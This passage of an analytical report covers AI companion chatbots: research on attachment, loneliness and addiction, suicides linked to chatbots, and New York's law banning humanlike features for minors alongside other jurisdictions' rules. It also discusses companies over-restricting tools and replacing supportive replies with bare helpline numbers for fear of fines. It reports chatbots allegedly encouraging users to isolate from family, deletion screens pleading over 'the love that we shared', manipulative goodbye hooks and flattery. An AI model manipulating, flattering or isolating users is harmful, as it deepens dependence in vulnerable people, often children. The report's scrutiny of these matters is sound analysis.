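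In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Claypool treats the announcement as an admission that the product harms young people, though a company facing several lawsuits might do the same just to limit its liability. The policy leaves the characters' humanlike features unchanged for adults.

### Does attachment make people lonelier?

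If distressed people are drawn to companion apps, as Luka's research suggests, heavy use and distress will be correlated even if the apps do no harm. Studies of harm have to account for this.

Some evidence suggests that the apps help. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts, though a survey can't show what would have happened without it. Another Harvard Business School study, which tested 15-minute chats over a week, found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness temporarily, and more than watching YouTube videos did. Claypool reports both findings and accepts that some people benefit, but notes that the effects of longer use are less well understood.

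Claypool contrasts them with a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with nearly 1,000 participants. By the end, those who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Claypool takes this to suggest that relying on AI companions can make people lonelier.

The trial doesn't show that, because the researchers did not randomize how long people used the chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond a short daily minimum. People who were having a lonely month may have talked to the chatbot more. Someone who lost a job that month, for example, would have had fewer people to talk to and more hours to fill. Adjusting for how lonely participants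 were at the start can't rule this out, because their circumstances could change during the trial. The trial also used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, although Claypool inserts the words "an AI companion product" into a quotation from the study.

Both findings could reflect a real effect of the chatbots. A conversation might make someone feel less lonely that evening and therefore less inclined to call a friend. Claypool suggests something similar, arguing that loneliness is the brain's signal to look for company. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require a trial that assigned people different amounts of chatbot use and recorded how much time they spent with other people.

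Claypool also draws on a 2016 study of about 400 people, in which suicidal thoughts were lowest among those in happy relationships, higher among single people, and highest among those in unhappy relationships. Claypool compares an AI companion to a long-distance partner whom the user can never meet, a relationship bound to frustrate some people eventually. But the study was about relationships between humans, so it doesn't show whether having an AI companion is more like being in an unhappy relationship or being single with a hobby.

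*Counterfeit Companionship* lists eleven suicides that families or journalists have linked to chatbots. Eight involved ChatGPT, two Character.AI and one Chai. The list can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, because ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in 2025 and some people in any group that large will die by suicide. But records of the conversations can be strong evidence about a particular case. Several families allege that ChatGPT encouraged a relative to withdraw from the people close to them. Such encouragement could be dangerous even from a chatbot without a humanlike manner, though it may well be more persuasive when it seems to come from a friend.

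OpenAI has estimated that 1.2 million people a week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, show signs of emotional attachment to the chatbot. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them are worse off.

### People who say they are addicted

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive use of chatbots. These users reported conflict with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop, both of which are recognized components of behavioural addiction. The researchers found the entries by searching for terms such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the study can't show how common the problem is. Some critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because they see too little evidence that chatbot use stops people from functioning.

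The three types in the title are escapist roleplay, "pseudosocial" companionship, and the "epistemic rabbit hole", in which the attraction is information. Only companionship clearly depends on relating to the chatbot as a person. According to Shen and colleagues, in all three types the chatbot, like a genie, lets people get exactly what they want with very little effort. A plain chatbot with no name or feelings could do that too. Making chatbots less humanlike might therefore help people attached to a companion but do little for those who can't stop asking questions.

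Shen and colleagues also quote the message that Character.AI showed to people who were deleting their accounts. It warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". It's hard to see what purpose that line served other than to change their minds. Like Replika's deletion screen, it is stronger evidence of intent than a chat reply.

### What users want

Many adults want humanlike features and protest when companies take them away. After Character.AI tightened its safety measures in response to Garcia's lawsuit, one user complained that the characters felt "so soulless now". When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, some ChatGPT users grieved, as Replika users had. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should act like a friend "only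 if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing".

These protests support a serious objection to Public Citizen's case, which is that a rule making companions colder would take away something informed adults value and pay for. Claypool answers that the protests may be a symptom of dependence. People who depend on opioids, alcohol or tobacco also suffer when they stop, and on this view Luka exploited its users' dependence by restoring erotic roleplay.

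Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the attachment was harmful, because people also grieve when a good friend moves abroad. In a University of Toledo study of 14 Replika users, nine felt some attachment, and most of those nine expected to be upset if they lost their companion. People who were dependent might well give the same answers as people who had found something good.

It would be more informative to know whether people use a companion more than they want to, and whether they have tried and failed to cut down. It would also help to know how they fare after losing it. If the distress fades within weeks, people see more of their friends, and few want the companion back, they were probably dependent on it. If they still miss it months later and nothing has replaced it, it was probably giving them something they needed.

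Researchers could test this by recruiting willing, long-term users and paying a random half of them to give up their companions for two or three months, with support for anyone who struggled. The pause would have to outlast any withdrawal. Luka's cut-off date also created something close to a natural experiment, because people who joined Replika just before 1 February 2023 could get erotic roleplay back and people who joined just after could not. Comparing the two groups would show how that one feature helped or harmed people, but not how the whole relationship affected them.

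Whichever explanation is right, removing a feature overnight is a bad way to protect people who are already attached. Some lose a comfort, and others go through withdrawal without warning. A company could first stop offering the feature to new users, then give existing users notice and phase it out.

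## New York's ban on humanlike features for minors, and other rules

The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death and the complaint about Replika apply general laws on defective products and deceptive business practices to humanlike chatbots. New York has passed a law about the humanlike features themselves. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which bans companies from giving children chatbots with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state's attorney general, Letitia James, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

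### The twelve categories

Six of the categories describe humanlike behaviour. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them;
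- engage in flattery or sycophancy;
- ask about the user's emotions, or comment on them, beyond directly answering what the user wrote;
- use health information or "matters personal to the user" that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The seventh category covers deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", and the eighth lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The last four concern dangerous content and conduct: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and sexual material.

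The first category makes no exception for characters that everybody understands are fictional. A history app that lets a 14-year-old interview Abraham Lincoln is suggesting that its chatbot is a real human individual, and so is a language app with an imaginary waiter. Companies can defend companion apps for adults as enjoyable stories, but that defence won't help them in New York when the user is a child.

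The deception category covers any output with a "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, even if no one intended to deceive them. Legislators also assumed that chatbots are not sentient, so if a chatbot told a child that nobody knows whether it has feelings, the reply might count as deceptive, even though it would be a fair summary of the debate.

The rule on personal information addresses Megan Garcia's worry, raised in the Senate, that a chatbot's memory builds a psychiatric profile of each child. It restricts how a chatbot uses old information but doesn't stop the company from storing it. Hochul therefore overstated the rule at the signing when she said that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive health information about minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

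The rule could also block useful reminders. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar the next, the rule may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. A company could reduce the danger by having the chatbot tell everyone who asks about that bar that it contains peanuts. It could also let parents enter allergies in the settings, since the rule only covers information that came from the user.

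### Who is covered

The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This appears to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The law exempts chatbots for a business's internal use. It also exempts those for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

The Business Council (2026), which represents New York employers, argued that an earlier version of the bill was so broad that it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the signed law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants.

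The law bans only humanlike features, so a plain homework chatbot remains legal. But filtering out every compliment and opinion is difficult, and a company that doesn't trust its filters may block minors entirely. Still, there is a good reason to cover general assistants, because young people confide in them too. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

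Tech companies have lobbied in other states over which products chatbot rules should cover. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that these companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

The age checks also affect adults. A company may offer the listed features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor, so everyone in New York gets the children's version until they pass a check. An adult would have to pass one to have a romantic companion, or to have an ordinary assistant remember a heart condition from one week to the next.

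The law limits the burden of age checks somewhat by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information immediately afterwards. A user's own word is enough to show that they are a minor but not that they are an adult.

The Business Council also saw a contradiction between the bill's requirement to check ages and its definition of the "covered minors" it protects, who are users the company actually knows to be under 18. The two rules can work together. A company that never checks breaks the law even if it doesn't know its users' ages, while a company that checks properly but mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult apparently doesn't.

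The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law doesn't define a violation. It covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" in a conversation, so a single banned reply might count as a violation. If each reply counted separately, the penalties for a thousand of them could reach $25 million.

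The start date in the law is 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, which Bot Mutiny couldn't reconcile with the law's text. The date could still change, because New York governors sometimes sign a bill after agreeing with legislators on changes that the legislature will pass later.

### What happened to the ban on "I"

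When Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026, the New York State Senate's announcement, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, listed pronouns among the unsafe features. The original bill, *S. 9051* (2026), barred a chatbot from describing itself with "I", "my" or "me". Legislators removed that ban in the first amended version, *S. 9051--A* (2026), and never restored it.

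| Provision | January 2026 bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Flattery | Banned if the chatbot puts it ahead of the user's safety | Banned altogether |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed | No provision; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Proof of age | At least one method | More than one method, and a user's word can't establish adulthood |
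| Research and technical help | No exemption | Exempt if the chatbot can't respond on other topics |

Dropping the pronoun ban probably does children little harm, since the Stanford students were polite even to a computer that never said "I". The ban would also have forced companies to rewrite many harmless sentences.

The change to flattery matters more. The January bill listed flattery and personal opinions as examples of how a chatbot might simulate companionship. The signed law makes each a separate category, so a chatbot could break the rule without behaving like a companion. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

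### Three replies to a 15-year-old

In the invented examples below, the first reply greets a returning user, the second answers a question about an essay, and the third answers a student who has just described having panic attacks. The third begins with a sentence the Future of Privacy Forum used to illustrate the problem.

| Reply | Possible categories | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "I missed you! Please don't log off again, I get so lonely." | Human emotions, personal relationship, emotional appeal | Very little |
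| "Good question. I think your second paragraph is the strongest." | Flattery, personal opinion | Whether accurate praise is flattery, and whether "I think" turns feedback into a personal opinion |
| "I'm proud of you for telling me that. Have you talked to your mum about it?" | Human emotions, flattery, personal relationship | Whether a stock phrase of encouragement claims an emotion |

A company can easily rewrite the second reply as "The second paragraph is the strongest because it has the most evidence", which is at least as useful and contains no "I think". The third is harder to fix because it directs the student towards a parent, which legislators surely want, and a colder answer might discourage a frightened teenager from saying more. A company worried about fines might replace the whole reply with a helpline number.

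The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of what is allowed, and a narrower definition would also help. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a bill under which validating a user's wishes is "sycophantic" only if the chatbot does it for a particular primary purpose. This definition would protect honest praise for an essay, but a regulator would then need evidence of the purpose, which is usually in a company's internal documents.

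New York's list also fits the evidence on engagement rather poorly. In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply was the hook, which claims no relationship and makes no obvious emotional appeal, so it may not fall into any category. The engagement category applies only when a chatbot's outputs override its safety guardrails. The list also omits artificial typing delays, although the attorney general could try to add both the delays and the hook under the eighth category.

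The law restricts the use of remembered personal details, but using them did not make a chatbot more engaging in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Both studies tested adults, and a feature can harm a child without lengthening conversations. Still, a legislator mainly worried about how long children spend with chatbots would probably have restricted the hook first.

### Notices and reminders

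Most states with chatbot laws have not gone this far. LaCasse counted twelve states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills across 37 states that year. Typical provisions require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for responding to users in crisis.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is the best-known example. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter explain in *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". Humanlike design helps determine which products the law covers, but the law doesn't ban it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, when companies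 know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Unlike New York's new law, SB 243 lets people sue if a violation injures them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. It separately bans manipulative techniques, but only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

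Notices like these help counter a chatbot's pretense of being a person but do much less to address attachment. California's reminder appears every three hours, which is about twice the average daily use of Character.AI that Claypool reports, so a typical user would never see it.

More frequent reminders could do harm. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that telling isolated people that a companion isn't human may deepen their distress, since they may have turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else. This worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A direct test would randomly assign companion users to different reminders and measure their loneliness, app use and contact with other people over several months. Until someone runs one, a single clear notice at the start seems easier to justify than repeated interruptions during a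 painful conversation.

China's internet regulator proposed a broader set of duties in December 2025, in draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required emotional companion services to offer an easy way out and not obstruct users who wanted to leave. Such a rule directly addresses manipulative responses to a user's goodbye, such as pleading, pretending to grab the user's arm or promising one more thing.

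### Duties to assess, and other bans

In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill than SB 243, because he feared that it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. He wrote in his veto message that the state can't prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". California added to SB 243 in September 2026, when he signed SB 1119. Under SB 1119, companies must examine how their chatbots could harm children and explain what they have done to prevent it. They must also undergo an independent audit. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour.

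The newest laws in California and New York create different incentives. California's SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so a company can defend itself by showing that it tested its chatbot and fixed the problems it found. New York's law has no such defence, so a company with careful procedures could still be liable for what its chatbot told one child. California's approach allows more mistakes and depends heavily on how good the auditors are. New York's is easier for a parent to understand, but it gives companies a reason to remove anything borderline.

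Public Citizen's model state law is closer to New York's. It would keep minors away from chatbots with a "human-like feature," a term that covers conveying emotions or seeking an emotional relationship with the user. It exempts social formalities, which probably include "Good question" in the second reply above. Maine legislators considered a similar bill, LD 2162, in 2026.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors nationwide, require age checks, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. Congress had done little to regulate AI by the time Hochul signed New York's law, according to Levy, and President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves.

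States can also use their existing consumer protection laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. These lawsuits can protect adults as well as children and don't depend on checking users' ages, but the states have to prove deception or harm, whereas New York can penalize a company for using a listed feature without proving either.

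Some critics think the fears behind all these measures are exaggerated. *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), points out that people have had similar fears about television, video games and social media for decades. That history is a reason to be cautious about such fears, but it is weak evidence about a product that can tell a child it loves them. ITIF itself accepts that gambling-like features, such as random rewards, exploit children's inability to see that they are being manipulated.

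### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Tech:NYC has also raised a First Amendment objection to New York's law, and each side can cite an earlier Supreme Court decision. In 2011 the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the games were protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Neither decision settles the question, because New York's law combines age checks with restrictions on speech that is mostly not sexual. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech at all, and if other courts agree with her, the objection largely fails.

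If courts treat chatbot output as speech, some of New York's prohibitions will be easier to defend than others. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims, so the state would have a fairly strong case for stopping a company's chatbot from telling a child that it is human. A compliment or an opinion about an essay isn't a false statement of fact, so the state would need a different justification for banning it, such as evidence that flattery makes children dependent. If a court finds one clause invalid, the rest of the law stays in force.
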